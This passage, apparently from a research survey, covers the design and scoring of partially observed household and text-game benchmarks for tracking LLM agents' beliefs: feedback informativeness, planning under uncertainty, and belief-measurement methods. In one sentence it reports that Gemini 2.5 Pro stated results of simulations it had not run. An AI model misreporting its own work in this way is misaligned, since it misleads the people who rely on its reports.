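Putting the mug in one of five places at random cuts the script's success to 20%, but a longer script can check all five. It goes to the counter, sink, dishwasher, cupboard and fridge in turn, opens any that have a door, and tries to take the mug at each. That takes 13 commands, and two more put the mug on the table. Refused commands leave the kitchen unchanged, so the 15-command script works wherever the mug is. A tight step limit would make this script fail, but it would also fail agents that searched sensibly and were unlucky.

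In a better variant, the agent must put the mug on the table and then move the kettle from the stove to the mug's original location. The long script still delivers the mug, but its destination for the kettle is fixed in advance and will be right one time in five. An agent has to remember where it found the mug, even after moving it. The simulator can easily check the result because it stores the mug's starting location. It makes sense to run a few such scripts on every task before testing any model, and to change any task that a script solves.

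Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built matched pairs of this kind. In one pair, the agent rearranges coloured blocks and can hold one block in reserve. It knows what the reserve contains in the basic version and has to check in the altered version. With GPT-4o and a planner that revised its plan after each failure, success at building a single stack fell from 80% to 4%. With a planner that prompted GPT-4o to gather information first, it fell from 84% to 34%. Hiding the reserve's contents did not always lower success, though. On a task with several stacks, another version of the plan-revising method scored 48% with the contents known and 50% with them hidden.

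Fang and Ke also tested false information. The agent mixed paints to match a colour, and in one version some tubes had the wrong label. The information-gathering planner's success rate fell from 84% to 36%. A wrong label is harder to deal with than a missing one because the agent has no reason to check the label until the paint comes out the wrong colour.

#### Similar objects

Including several objects of the same kind makes a task depend on identity only if the goal requires a particular one. In one ProcWorld episode, GPT-4o had to put a pencil in a bowl on a side table. It picked up a pencil, searched the bedroom and came to the side table, where it saw a bowl and another pencil. One more action would apparently have finished the task. Instead it walked on, put its pencil in a box on the bed and carried the box back to the side table. Then it put the pencil that was already there into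 the bowl. Any pencil counted, so the agent never needed to know which one it had.

A request for "the mug you washed earlier" would require that knowledge. It would also require a belief store that keeps separate entries for objects with the same label. The store that Cheng and colleagues evaluated indexes objects by label, so if two cups are both labeled "cup", it can hold only one of them.

#### Facts that go stale

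A belief becomes stale when the world changes and the agent doesn't update its record. If the agent causes every change, careful bookkeeping is enough to prevent this. But bookkeeping can fail in small ways. In one Ego2World run involving coffee, the agent's software recorded an object's exact location, then later replaced the entry with a vaguer one that gave only the area.

Changes that the agent does not cause are harder to deal with. In the grid game, hazards can spread to neighbouring cells at every step, and the game periodically moves the agent somewhere else. In a household version, another person could move the mug while the agent is in the next room. The agent then has to judge how far to trust an old observation and whether it is worth looking again. The designer should make sure the agent can discover the change in time, because otherwise the task tests luck.

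Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried to isolate these factors by varying one at a time, with five games for each setting. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps and did worse when it was moved less often. They suggest that frequent moves served as free exploration. The difference could also be noise, given so few games, but it is a reason to check whether a disruption may be making a task easier.

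#### Tasks in a chain

Running several tasks in the same kitchen without resetting it gives the agent a reason to remember things that the current task does not require. If the agent found the mug in one of five equally likely places during the first task and kept track of where it was, it can go straight there in the third. An agent that has to search again needs three looks on average.

In Ego2World, the state of the kitchen carries over from one task to the next within each episode. The main comparison has 105 tasks in 18 episodes. The drawback is that damage also carries over. If the agent pours away the milk in the first task, it may fail the fourth for that reason alone, so the 105 results are not independent. Cheng and colleagues account for this by treating whole episodes as the unit when they estimate uncertainty.

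### Cautious plans and plans built on assumptions

An agent that cannot see everything can explore first or act on a guess. Huang and colleagues compared these approaches in October 2026, using DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

Their first environment was Coin Collector, a navigation game with nine numbered rooms. The agent knew which room it was in and which room had the coin, but not how the rooms connected. A cautious agent could plan only with connections it had observed, so it would move into an unexplored room, read what was there and plan again. An assumption-based agent assumed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin, replanning when the simulator rejected a move. Each approach had a planner version, which wrote the actions itself, and a formalizer version, which described the world in PDDL so that a conventional program could do the planning.

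Some assumption-based agents also received ten priors, which are statements about how often certain rooms adjoin, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. Huang and colleagues chose the 100 test maps to make these priors informative, and calculated the percentages from the same maps.

The table gives averages over the three models for the planners. A failed attempt is usually a plan that ended in a refused action.

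| Planner | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, no priors | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Assumption-based, no priors | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Assumption-based, with priors | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |

Success rates were almost identical, and a simple search program without any language model also solved every problem. A designer who looked only at completed tasks would therefore miss how the approaches differed. Without priors, guessing saved about half a call per problem but led to nearly three refused plans. Both the savings and the failures were larger on the longest routes, which took five or six moves.

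With priors, the assumption-based planners used 42% fewer calls than the cautious ones, close to the reduction of about 40% that Huang and colleagues report. But the cautious agents never received the priors, because Huang and colleagues count even choosing the likelier door as commitment, so the comparison mixes the value of having the information with the value of acting on it. Of the reduction of 1.84 calls, 0.58 came from guessing without priors and 1.26 appeared when the priors were added. An agent that explored cautiously but tried the likeliest door first might get much of the benefit with fewer failures. Huang and colleagues tested planners that began with assumptions and became cautious after some failures. With priors, these averaged 1.05 failed attempts and 2.87 calls.

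The formalizers often wrote the high-percentage connections into their PDDL files as though they were certain, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat priors nearly as facts. The format may be part of the reason, since an ordinary PDDL file can't express "83%" and the model has to include the connection or leave it out. Accepting one 83% connection is also a sensible bet, but accepting several is riskier. Five of the ten statements had percentages between 81 and 86, and if they were independent, all five would hold in only 39% of maps.

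Stronger evidence comes from Gemini-3-Flash, whose failures from contradicting something it had been told or had observed rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when it had priors. The other two models did not show this increase. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put back a likely connection after seeing that it was absent. All the priors were accurate, so the study does not measure the effect of inaccurate ones.

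The formalizer DeepSeek-Flash was cautious about unseen rooms but still failed 1.59 times per problem. Of those failures, 96% came from files that gave the wrong location for the agent, typically because the model had copied the starting room instead of updating it.

The second environment was the five-room house, where the agent had to carry an object from one room to another. Huang and colleagues put objects in realistic places and supplied no priors. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved 98–100% of the problems as planners. The assumption-based versions averaged 3.74 calls and the cautious ones 5.79, and the cautious ones again had fewer failed attempts. The formalizers solved only 26–75% of the problems, and here the cautious versions failed more often than the others. The main difficulty seems to have been writing a correct description of the house.

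### Realistic or arbitrary placements

For the same two models, guessing without priors saved 35% of calls in the house but only 11% in Coin Collector. This is probably because the models' training data contains information about where slippers are usually kept, but not about what lies west of room 8. The two environments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would compare scores in the same houses with objects placed realistically and with the objects shuffled.

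When objects are in realistic places, common sense helps the agent find them, as in the earlier mug example, where knowing the likelier places shortened the search. Placing objects arbitrarily removes that help, which isolates tracking. If the mug is equally likely to be in any of the five places, every search order takes three looks on average, as long as the agent never searches the same place twice. Extra looks over many episodes are then a sign of poor tracking, and the log shows which searches were repeats. Shuffling the objects also reduces the advantage of a model that memorised the published layouts.

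The agent should be told when objects are placed arbitrarily. Otherwise it may spend its first ten actions looking for milk in sensible places, and the test will penalize good reasoning.

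## Deciding how much a failure message reveals

When a simulator refuses an action, its designer has to decide what text to return. If the message describes the kitchen, an agent can succeed without remembering anything, but if it explains nothing, the agent may have to guess.

Suppose the agent tries to take the mug out of the dishwasher, which has been closed since the start of the episode. The table lists the main kinds of feedback, roughly from least to most revealing.

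| Feedback | What the agent gets | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The usual local view | Whether the action worked and, if not, why |
| ALFWorld's reply | "Nothing happens" | Whether the command was badly worded, pointless or blocked, and by what |
| Bare failure | "Failed" | Which precondition failed |
| First violated precondition | "The dishwasher is closed" | Where the mug is, and whether anything else is wrong |
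| State changes | The reason, plus a list of what has changed nearby | How the changes affect the plan |
| Suggested repair | "Open the dishwasher first" | Nothing, for this step |

Which kind of feedback reveals more depends on the rest of the design. If the local view includes what the agent is holding, the agent learns as much from silence as from a bare failure message, because it can see that its hand is empty. A list of changes without the reason for the failure would not help here, because the dishwasher was closed from the start and its door would not be on the list.

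### Counting the bits

Bits measure how much information a message contains. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If an action has three preconditions, each equally likely to hold or not, there are eight possible combinations, and the action fails in seven of them.

A bare failure rules out only the combination in which every precondition holds, so the agent gains only log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The chance that any particular precondition holds falls from 1/2 to 3/7.

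If the message names the first violated precondition, the agent also learns that the earlier ones hold:

| First violated | Combinations left | Information | Chance, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precondition | 4 | 1 bit | 4/7 |
| Second | 2 | 2 bits | 2/7 |
| Third | 1 | 3 bits | 1/7 |

The average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 7, or 1.57 bits, about eight times as much as a bare failure message gives. A message listing every violated precondition would always leave one combination and give 3 bits.

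The order in which the simulator checks preconditions therefore affects what a failure message reveals. If it checks for the mug before checking whether the door is open, the agent can learn what is in a closed dishwasher by trying to take things from it. It is safer to check first what the agent could already know, such as its own position and whether its hand is free, then the door, and then the contents.

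Real agents usually know more than the one in this example. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) lists three reasons why taking an object can fail in ALFWorld: the object is not there, the agent's hand is full, or the agent is somewhere else. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is at the counter and 99% sure that its hand is free, but only 50% sure that the mug is there. A bare failure message now gives it 0.97 bits and makes it 98% sure that the mug is missing. An agent that had lost track of its hand and its position would learn much less from the same message, so a message that reveals little can still reward good tracking.

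A bare failure message tests belief tracking only if the agent had some way of knowing why the action failed. Suppose exactly one of three preconditions fails, nothing the agent has seen indicates which, and it has two actions left, one to fix the problem and one to try again. The agent succeeds every time if the message names the failed precondition, but only one time in three if the message reports just the failure, however good its memory is. To find such cases, a designer can check, for each refused action, whether an agent with perfect recall of the log could have identified the cause. If it could not, the message needs more detail, or the agent needs a way to inspect the object.

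### What "Nothing happens" can mean

ALFWorld's reply "Nothing happens" is less informative than a message that only reports failure, because Shridhar and colleagues also used it for commands that change nothing. In an example from *RewardFlow* (2026), an agent goes to a cabinet, reads that it is closed, and enters the same "go to" command again. It gets this reply although it is already at the cabinet, which it opens on the next step. If the agent had concluded that it had never reached the cabinet, it would have replaced a correct belief with a wrong one. Guessing also wastes steps, because a rejected command still uses one up, as *PACE* (2026) points out.

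The harness, the software around the model, can change how the agent interprets the reply. *Cortex* (2026) includes an ALFWorld prompt saying that this reply means the last action was invalid and that the model should try more options. That is good advice after a misspelled object name, but misleading at the cabinet. The harness also returns a separate message when the model's output contains no action, which helps the agent distinguish that error from a failed action. Two ALFWorld scores may therefore come from agents that had different amounts of help in interpreting the same reply.

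*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a failure message led to a lasting mistake. The model DeepSeek-V3 had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in ALFWorld, where an agent can carry only one object. It first picked up a hand towel. When it then tried to take a bar of soap, and later the cloth it needed, the game replied "Nothing happens". The agent's system kept notes on what it had learned, and it recorded these failures as problems with the objects. Four of the five notes printed in the paper describe the cloth as something the agent could not interact with.

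The agent also failed to clean the towel at the sink. A full hand can't explain that, since an agent in ALFWorld has to hold an object to clean it. The game probably doesn't treat hand towels as washable. If so, the same reply had two different causes within a few steps. Yu and colleagues picked this run to illustrate how their method fails, so we can't use it to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

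A message can also suggest the wrong cause. In ScienceWorld, a text simulator for school science tasks, the same model tried to pick up a battery that was in another room. The simulator returned a message that no known action matched the input, and the agent attributed the failure to how it had worded the command. The same command worked once the agent returned to the battery's room. For a test of belief correction, such a message is worse than one that reports only failure, because an agent that trusts it will revise the wrong belief. Test designers therefore need to check each message against the rule that triggers it.

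### Messages that do the tracking

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues described Ego2World's feedback as deliberately minimal, but some messages in their sample runs revealed more than the failed precondition. In one run, the agent moved a kettle to the sink and later tried to take it from the upper cabinet, its earlier location. The simulator returned a message that the kettle was not in the cabinet and that its current position was the sink.

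If the kettle could equally well have been in any of five places, the first half of that reply gives 0.32 bits of information and the whole reply gives 2.32. An agent that gets such replies hardly needs a memory. It can try to take an object from anywhere, read where the object is, and go there. The first half alone would have exposed the stale belief and left the agent to work out where the kettle was.

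Suggested repairs leave the acting model even less to work out. In the May version, a language model could propose a corrected action after a refusal. Its prompt included the reasons for the failure and lists of the storage places, appliances and objects in the episode. In the October version, Cheng and colleagues had the simulator generate the repair from the hidden state. The harness then carries out the repair and retries the original action, so the acting model does not have to understand what went wrong.

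Such repairs made up 20% of the 322,748 actions attempted in the October comparison of six models, ranging from 17% for GPT-5.5 to 25% for GLM-5. Even with the repairs, each model fully completed only four to seven of the 105 tasks. Repairs did not always help. In one run of the separate memory study, a repair sent the agent to a drawer, and the simulator then rejected four attempts to pick up scissors. The log labels each repair, so a researcher can separate the simulator's contribution from the agent's.

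### AsgardBench: the same tasks with three levels of feedback

The most direct way to measure the effect of feedback is to vary it while keeping the tasks the same. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, does this with 108 household tasks of 12 types, set in kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms in the 3D simulator AI2-THOR. In one task, the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may start out clean or dirty, and empty or full. The sink may contain food or utensils that the agent has to remove before the tap will run. The same instruction can therefore require different plans, and the agent has to find out from images which one applies. The benchmark includes only tasks that a program with perfect knowledge of the scene was able to complete.

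Tupini and colleagues left navigation out of AsgardBench because it could obscure planning errors. A "find" command puts the agent in front of an object, and the simulator chooses a cupboard or drawer with enough room. The objects a task needs never start inside closed containers. AsgardBench therefore does not test searching, but the agent still has to keep track of other things, such as what it is holding and whether a plate is clean.

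At each turn, the model writes a complete plan, but the simulator executes only the first action. The model then receives images from before and after that action, its previous plan, its own notes, and a list of its past actions, each marked as a success or a failure. The prompt also contains the rules of the world, for example that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. These rules make a failure label without an explanation more useful, because the model can compare them with the images.

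Tupini and colleagues removed the success and failure marks in one variant and added a reason to each failure in another, for example that the egg was not visible. They also ran all three levels of feedback without images. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. For most models, this is the median over repeated runs, but GPT-5.2 had only one run.

| Model | Images: none | Images: success or failure | Images: detailed | No images: none | No images: success or failure | No images: detailed |
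|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
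| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Detailed feedback raised every score in the table except that of Kimi-K2.5 with images, which fell by 2.4 points, or fewer than three tasks. Without images, detailed feedback raised Kimi's score by 19.5 points. It probably did not help with images because the messages mostly contained facts already visible in the images. Tupini and colleagues nevertheless write that detailed feedback helped all models, and Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement repeats this.

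Detailed messages fully replaced the images for Qwen3-VL, which completed 38.3% of tasks with the messages alone and 32.4% with images and simple marks. A researcher who saw only the 38.3% might conclude that the model kept good track of the kitchen, even though the simulator was supplying much of the missing information after each mistake.

The weaker models' refused actions disproportionately involved what the agent was holding, such as trying to pick up a second object. An agent can track what it is holding from its own successful actions, without any pictures. A message that its hand is full corrects the mistake, so the score can rise even though the agent is no better at tracking.

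Microsoft acknowledges that detailed failure information can mask the real problem, and suggests that varying the feedback can isolate whether a gain comes from better perception, memory or planning. That seems optimistic, because a message that the mug must be in the sink helps an agent that misread the image, one that forgot where it had put the mug, and one that ignored the rule. Comparing runs with and without images only partly separates these causes.

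The three strongest models, all from late 2025, were not tested with detailed feedback or with no feedback, because of the cost. So the results don't show whether detailed messages would help a model that already completes about three-quarters of the tasks.

#### Other sources of the same information

Tupini and colleagues also removed three other aids while keeping the success and failure marks. AI2-THOR shows a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, so they had added a translucent hand to show that the agent was holding it. Without the hand, all six models they tested did worse. GLM-4.6V fell from 30.6% to 15.7%, while GPT-4o lost less than a point.

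Of the six models, the three stronger ones did worse without their own notes and the three weaker ones did better, perhaps because the weaker models' notes contained more mistakes. Kimi-K2.5 lost 7.7 points, and GPT-4o gained 6.5.

The third aid was the image from before the last action, which let the agent see whether anything had changed. Tupini and colleagues report that performance falls without this image, but in their full results four of eight models did better without it. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 72.5% to 78.7%. The marks already showed whether the action had worked, so the earlier image may have added little. It remained available in the runs without marks, so those runs did not test the agent with no feedback at all.

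### Ego2World's two interfaces

In May, Cheng and colleagues compared two feedback interfaces, Flow and Diff, using Qwen-Plus to plan in both. Flow gave the agent the current local state and the result of each action. Diff added a list of changes since the start of the episode and, after a refused action, further details. In a sample run, those details revealed that the coffee machine had to end up loaded, which is part of the answer. The table shows how many of the same 47 tasks succeeded with each interface.

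| Agent | Flow | Diff |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or visual queries | 44 (0.94) | 39 (0.83) |
| Memory and visual queries | 42 (0.89) | 42 (0.89) |

The more detailed interface did worse in one comparison and equally well in the other, which is too little evidence to conclude that detail is harmful. The gap of 0.11 is a net difference of five tasks, and Cheng and colleagues do not report which tasks succeeded under each interface. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the outcomes differed on exactly five tasks and Flow succeeded on all of them. Even then, a 5–0 split in either direction would occur one time in 16 if the interfaces were equally good. If seven tasks had succeeded only with Flow and two only with Diff, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

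The tasks are not independent either, because they come from only 12 episodes. The uncertainty in such comparisons can be large. In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues compared long episodes with and without memory and found a difference of 4 points in task success, with a 95% interval from 19 points in one direction to 11 in the other.

The success measure may also be too lenient to show the effect of feedback. A planner that filled in fixed templates, with no language model, succeeded on 43 of the 47 tasks, which leaves little room for better messages to help. The October version has stricter scoring but does not repeat the comparison.

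One reason extra feedback might not help, or might even do harm, is that failure messages stay in the prompt. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested this in ALFWorld by inserting either failed turns or neutral text of the same length, while keeping the game state and the number of remaining actions fixed. The failed turns lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text. In ordinary runs with the small model Qwen3-8B, success was 40.1% when the history contained no failures and 6.7% when failures took up at least 40% of it. Most of that larger gap probably arises because hard tasks produce more failures.

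*Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025) reports that small models (1.5 and 8 billion parameters) did worse in grid worlds as they received more forms of feedback. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), language models did best on the Lockbox task when their observations were moderately noisy. With perfect observations, they may have repeated the same actions in a loop that occasional errors could have broken. Stronger models may be less prone to these problems.

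A larger version of the Ego2World comparison could show whether the extra information changes a given model's success rate. If the true success rates were 94% and 83%, the comparison would need about 140 independent tasks per interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both interfaces on the same tasks and reporting the result for each task could reduce that number. The prompts should also be about equally long, so that the extra information is the only difference.

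## Measuring what the agent believes

The log of an episode contains the agent's actions and the simulator's replies, but not the agent's beliefs. A researcher has to extract those beliefs and choose a standard to compare them with. Comparing them with the hidden state measures their accuracy, but an agent can hold a false belief that is exactly what its evidence supports.

### True beliefs and supported beliefs

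Suppose the agent has looked everywhere except the dishwasher and the cupboard, and the evidence supports a 0.7 probability that the mug is in the dishwasher and 0.3 that it is in the cupboard. The mug is actually in the cupboard. An agent that reports 0.7 for the dishwasher has made no mistake, even though it favors the wrong location, while an agent that reports the cupboard with certainty is right only by luck, since the evidence favored the dishwasher.

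The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if not), so lower is better. For the statement "the mug is in the dishwasher", the careful agent scores 0.49 in this kitchen and the lucky one scores 0. Over many such kitchens, the careful agent averages 0.21, an agent that is always certain of the dishwasher averages 0.30, and one that is always certain of the cupboard averages 0.70. Comparing beliefs with the hidden state therefore favours supported beliefs only over many episodes, and it does not show that 0.21 is the best possible score here.

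Comparison with the ideal belief avoids both problems. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ ideal probability × log(ideal probability ÷ stated probability)

The score is zero when the two beliefs match. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that states 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.22 bits. An agent that rules out the cupboard would score infinity, so Filbry and colleagues raise every stated probability to at least one in a million. The agent then scores 5.1 bits. The opposite mistake gives a much lower score. If the evidence leaves only the dishwasher and the agent still gives the cupboard 0.3, it scores 0.51 bits.

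The two standards can rank the same answers differently. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, so the object is under cup 2 or cup 4. A judge that sees the object gives half marks to the belief "cups 2 and 4", because only half of it is true, and full marks to "cup 4" if the object happens to be there. Scoring against the evidence ranks "cups 2 and 4" best and "cup 4" worst, wherever the object is.

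A simulator can compute the ideal belief by listing every arrangement that fits the messages so far and rescaling the starting probabilities of those arrangements to sum to one. If the objects' places are independent and no message links them, the simulator can track each object separately, so ten objects with five possible places each need only 50 probabilities. Comparing the agent's belief with the ideal is fair only if the agent also knows the starting probabilities, which Filbry and colleagues put in the prompt.

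They also computed the ideal belief from the evidence the model had gathered, so a model that searched badly but reasoned well could still get a perfect score. In their main task, models identified an invented protein from the results of experiments. Without reasoning before the answer, all five models tested drifted far from the ideal within a few experiments and ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent did. With reasoning switched on, three recent open models came very close to the ideal in the simpler version of the task. In a version too complex to solve by formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had not run, but it matched the ideal once it could run code. Working out where one mug might be is easier than either version, so a large error by a current reasoning model in a household test is more likely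 to come from overlooking or misreading something than from the arithmetic.

### Reading a belief store

If the agent system keeps an explicit belief store, the researcher can compare it with the hidden state entry by entry. Suppose ten facts matter, and the store has six right, one wrong and three missing. Its coverage is 70% (7/10), and its accuracy is 86% on the facts it states (6/7) but 60% on all ten (6/10). The table shows why a single number is not enough.

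| Store | Accuracy on stated facts | Coverage | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six right, one wrong, three missing | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| The same, with guesses for the missing three, one of them right | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Four facts, all right | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Guessing raises the overall score, and saying little raises the accuracy.

The same store can also score quite differently when it is compared with the evidence the agent had. Two of the missing facts might concern the inside of a fridge that the agent never opened, and the wrong entry might be a cup that someone moved after the agent left the room. In that case, the agent had evidence about eight facts and recorded seven of them (88%) as the evidence supported, and its only lapse was failing to record the eighth.

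A store is easy to inspect. *Belief-State Engine* keeps a full probability distribution outside the language model, so an operator can audit it at every decision. But the store may not match what the model believes. In Cheng and colleagues' Ego2World, the harness updates the store and passes only part of it to the planning model. The store could be entirely correct while the model plans without the entry it needs, or a bug in the harness could make the store wrong.

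### Checking the world to correct the store

*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, June 2026) scores stores directly by terminal world-state accuracy, the share of all entries that match the hidden state at the end of an episode. This measure is like the "correct overall" column above. The paper uses three small simulated worlds that keep changing. One involves tools that depend on each other, and the other two are spatial, with movable objects, locks and changing routes.

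The agent, GPT-4o mini, could use a step on an environment probe, which returns the true value of one entry. Song and Cai's method, EnvProbe, scores each entry by adding four numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent checks the entry with the highest total. The numbers are the entry's importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the last check (reaching 1 after ten steps), and the agent's stated uncertainty. For example, suppose the mug's location is the most important entry (1.0), the next action depends on it (1.0), the agent checked it six steps ago (0.6), and the agent is 90% confident (0.1), for a total of 2.7. Suppose also that an entry about a kettle is less important (0.3), the next action does not involve it (0), the agent last checked it ten or more steps ago (1.0), and the agent is 60% confident (0.4), for a total of 1.7. The agent would check the mug's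 location.

In the tool world, EnvProbe ended with 43.1% of entries correct, compared with 31.3% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In the spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. But Song and Cai also list 38.7% for agents that made no checks in the spatial worlds, so it is unclear whether checking helped there. The 38.7% may come from a different set of runs, because another method has two different scores for the same worlds.

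Removing the agent's stated uncertainty from the sum raised accuracy in the tool world to 48.8% but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Every check uses a step that could have advanced the task, so an agent can form more accurate beliefs about the world but get less done. Stated uncertainty is also a poor guide to errors. If ten entries are wrong and the agent is confident about four of them, a method that checks only doubtful entries can find at most six.

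Terminal accuracy is a limited measure of belief because it ignores errors that the agent corrected before the end, even if they caused the task to fail. It also depends on where the agent looked as well as what it inferred, because each check supplies the true value.

### Asking questions during the episode

If an agent has no store, the researcher can ask it a question such as "Where is the mug, and how sure are you?" The researcher can ask in a copy of the episode and then discard the copy, or ask in the episode itself.

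Answers from separate copies may be inconsistent. An agent might give the dishwasher a probability of 0.6 in one copy and the cupboard 0.5 in another, which add up to more than 1. Filbry and colleagues tested this with questions about future events. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the probability rule being tested in more than half of the cases for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 3 of 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in one. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them, so the single-chat results don't necessarily mean the models held coherent beliefs all along.

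#### Words for degrees of certainty

*Agent-BRACE* (May 2026) describes an agent that writes down its beliefs before each action. One language model writes a list of short claims about the world, each with one of seven certainty words: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. A second model uses this list and the latest observation to choose the action. Both models are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

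Part of the first model's reward comes from a judge, another language model, which gives two scores. The state-tracking score is

(new facts recorded ÷ all new facts) × (1 − outdated claims ÷ all claims)

If the agent records three of four new facts and one of its ten claims is outdated, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. The state-correctness score is based on comparing each claim with the hidden state, and a true claim with the wrong certainty word earns half marks. If six of ten claims are correct, two earn half marks and two are wrong, the agent scores 0.7.

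Sin and colleagues object that this judge can reward a lucky guess, as in the cups example, because it compares claims with the truth. The reward also includes a bonus for spreading claims evenly over the seven words. An agent that has correctly confirmed everything would lose that bonus, so the agent's choice of words may partly reflect the reward rather than its confidence.

The average Brier score of the claims improved from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the chance level of 0.25, the score for giving every claim a probability of 0.5, although *Agent-BRACE* describes it as well below chance.

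The scoring may be part of the problem, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of about 0, although the prompt defines the word to mean that there is no evidence. Early on, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true, so those claims had an average Brier score of 0.68. If the scoring had counted "unknown" as 0.5, they would have scored 0.25. The strongest words were much more reliable, and at least 95% of the claims marked "confirmed" were true.

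On three kinds of TextWorld game, the agent built on Qwen3-4B had an average success rate of 79.3%, compared with 74.0% for a model trained to act directly. When it could use only two certainty words, "confirmed" and "unknown", its average was 65.3%. But beliefs that the judge scored higher did not always go with more success. When the developers removed the judge's two scores from the reward, the average fell from 79.3% to 75.3%, while success on the cooking games rose from 69% to 82%.

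### Reading the model's answer probabilities

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit. Comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" shows which answer the model favors and how strongly, without relying on its own description of its confidence. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, April 2026) uses this method to study agents that see something and then continue as if they had not. In the paper's opening example, the agent sees a knife on the table and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife.

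The True Belief Value measures an agent's belief at some point in an episode. A yes/no question, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", is added to the history, and the logit for "no" is subtracted from the logit for "yes". Because the wording may favour one answer, the same difference is calculated for the question with no history and subtracted from the first. The sign is then reversed if the true answer is "no", so the value is positive if the belief agrees with the hidden state and negative if it does not.

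For example, suppose the key is in the box, and the difference is 1.0 with the history and 2.5 without it. The corrected value is 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5, which counts as a false belief, even though the model would correctly answer "yes" if asked. The correction removes any bias in the wording, but it also removes what the model reasonably expected before the episode. The result measures how much the history changed the model's belief, which is not quite the same as what the model believes.

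#### One hundred neglected observations

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in ALFWorld in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. The agents were small models, some trained on expert examples and some by reinforcement learning. The researchers asked about the neglected fact at three points:

1. Before the action that led to the observation, the average value was close to zero, so the agents had no strong view.
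2. After the action but before the observation, it was clearly negative. The agents had formed a firm and false expectation.
3. After the observation, it rose slightly but stayed negative.

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The agents' false expectation at the second point may have been reasonable, since they had not yet seen the result. At the third point they failed by either standard, because the text in front of them contained the fact.

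The negative value at the third point is not very surprising, though, because the researchers chose cases in which the agent went on to ignore the observation. The more informative finding is that the error appeared as soon as the agent acted. The 100 cases can't show how often agents ignore observations, but in a separate count, ignored observations were the main problem in failed ALFWorld episodes.

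Long prompt histories do not seem to explain the inertia. When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed it.

They also compared the yes/no answers with the agents' next written thoughts in 100 sampled cases. The probe agreed with 96% of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes". This is good evidence that the probe predicts the agent's reasoning, but it does not test whether the size of the values measures confidence. The probe reads the first word of an answer, before any reasoning. Filbry and colleagues found that models update much worse without reasoning, so the method may underestimate an agent that reasons at length before acting. The method also needs access to logits, which companies often withhold for their strongest models.

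#### Correcting the belief

To find out whether the false beliefs caused the failures, Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the world to the history in the same cases. The True Belief Values became positive and the agents completed markedly more tasks. The researchers conclude that the agents could reason well enough once their beliefs were right. But the description may also have included information besides the neglected fact, such as the location of an object the agent had not found yet. Repeating only the neglected observation would be a cleaner test.

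The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), has the agent write three things before each action: what it expected to happen, whether the observation matched, and a revised description of the world. The description carries over to the next step and replaces most of the log. In the knife example, the agent would write that it had expected no knife on the table, that it saw one, and that there is a knife on the table.

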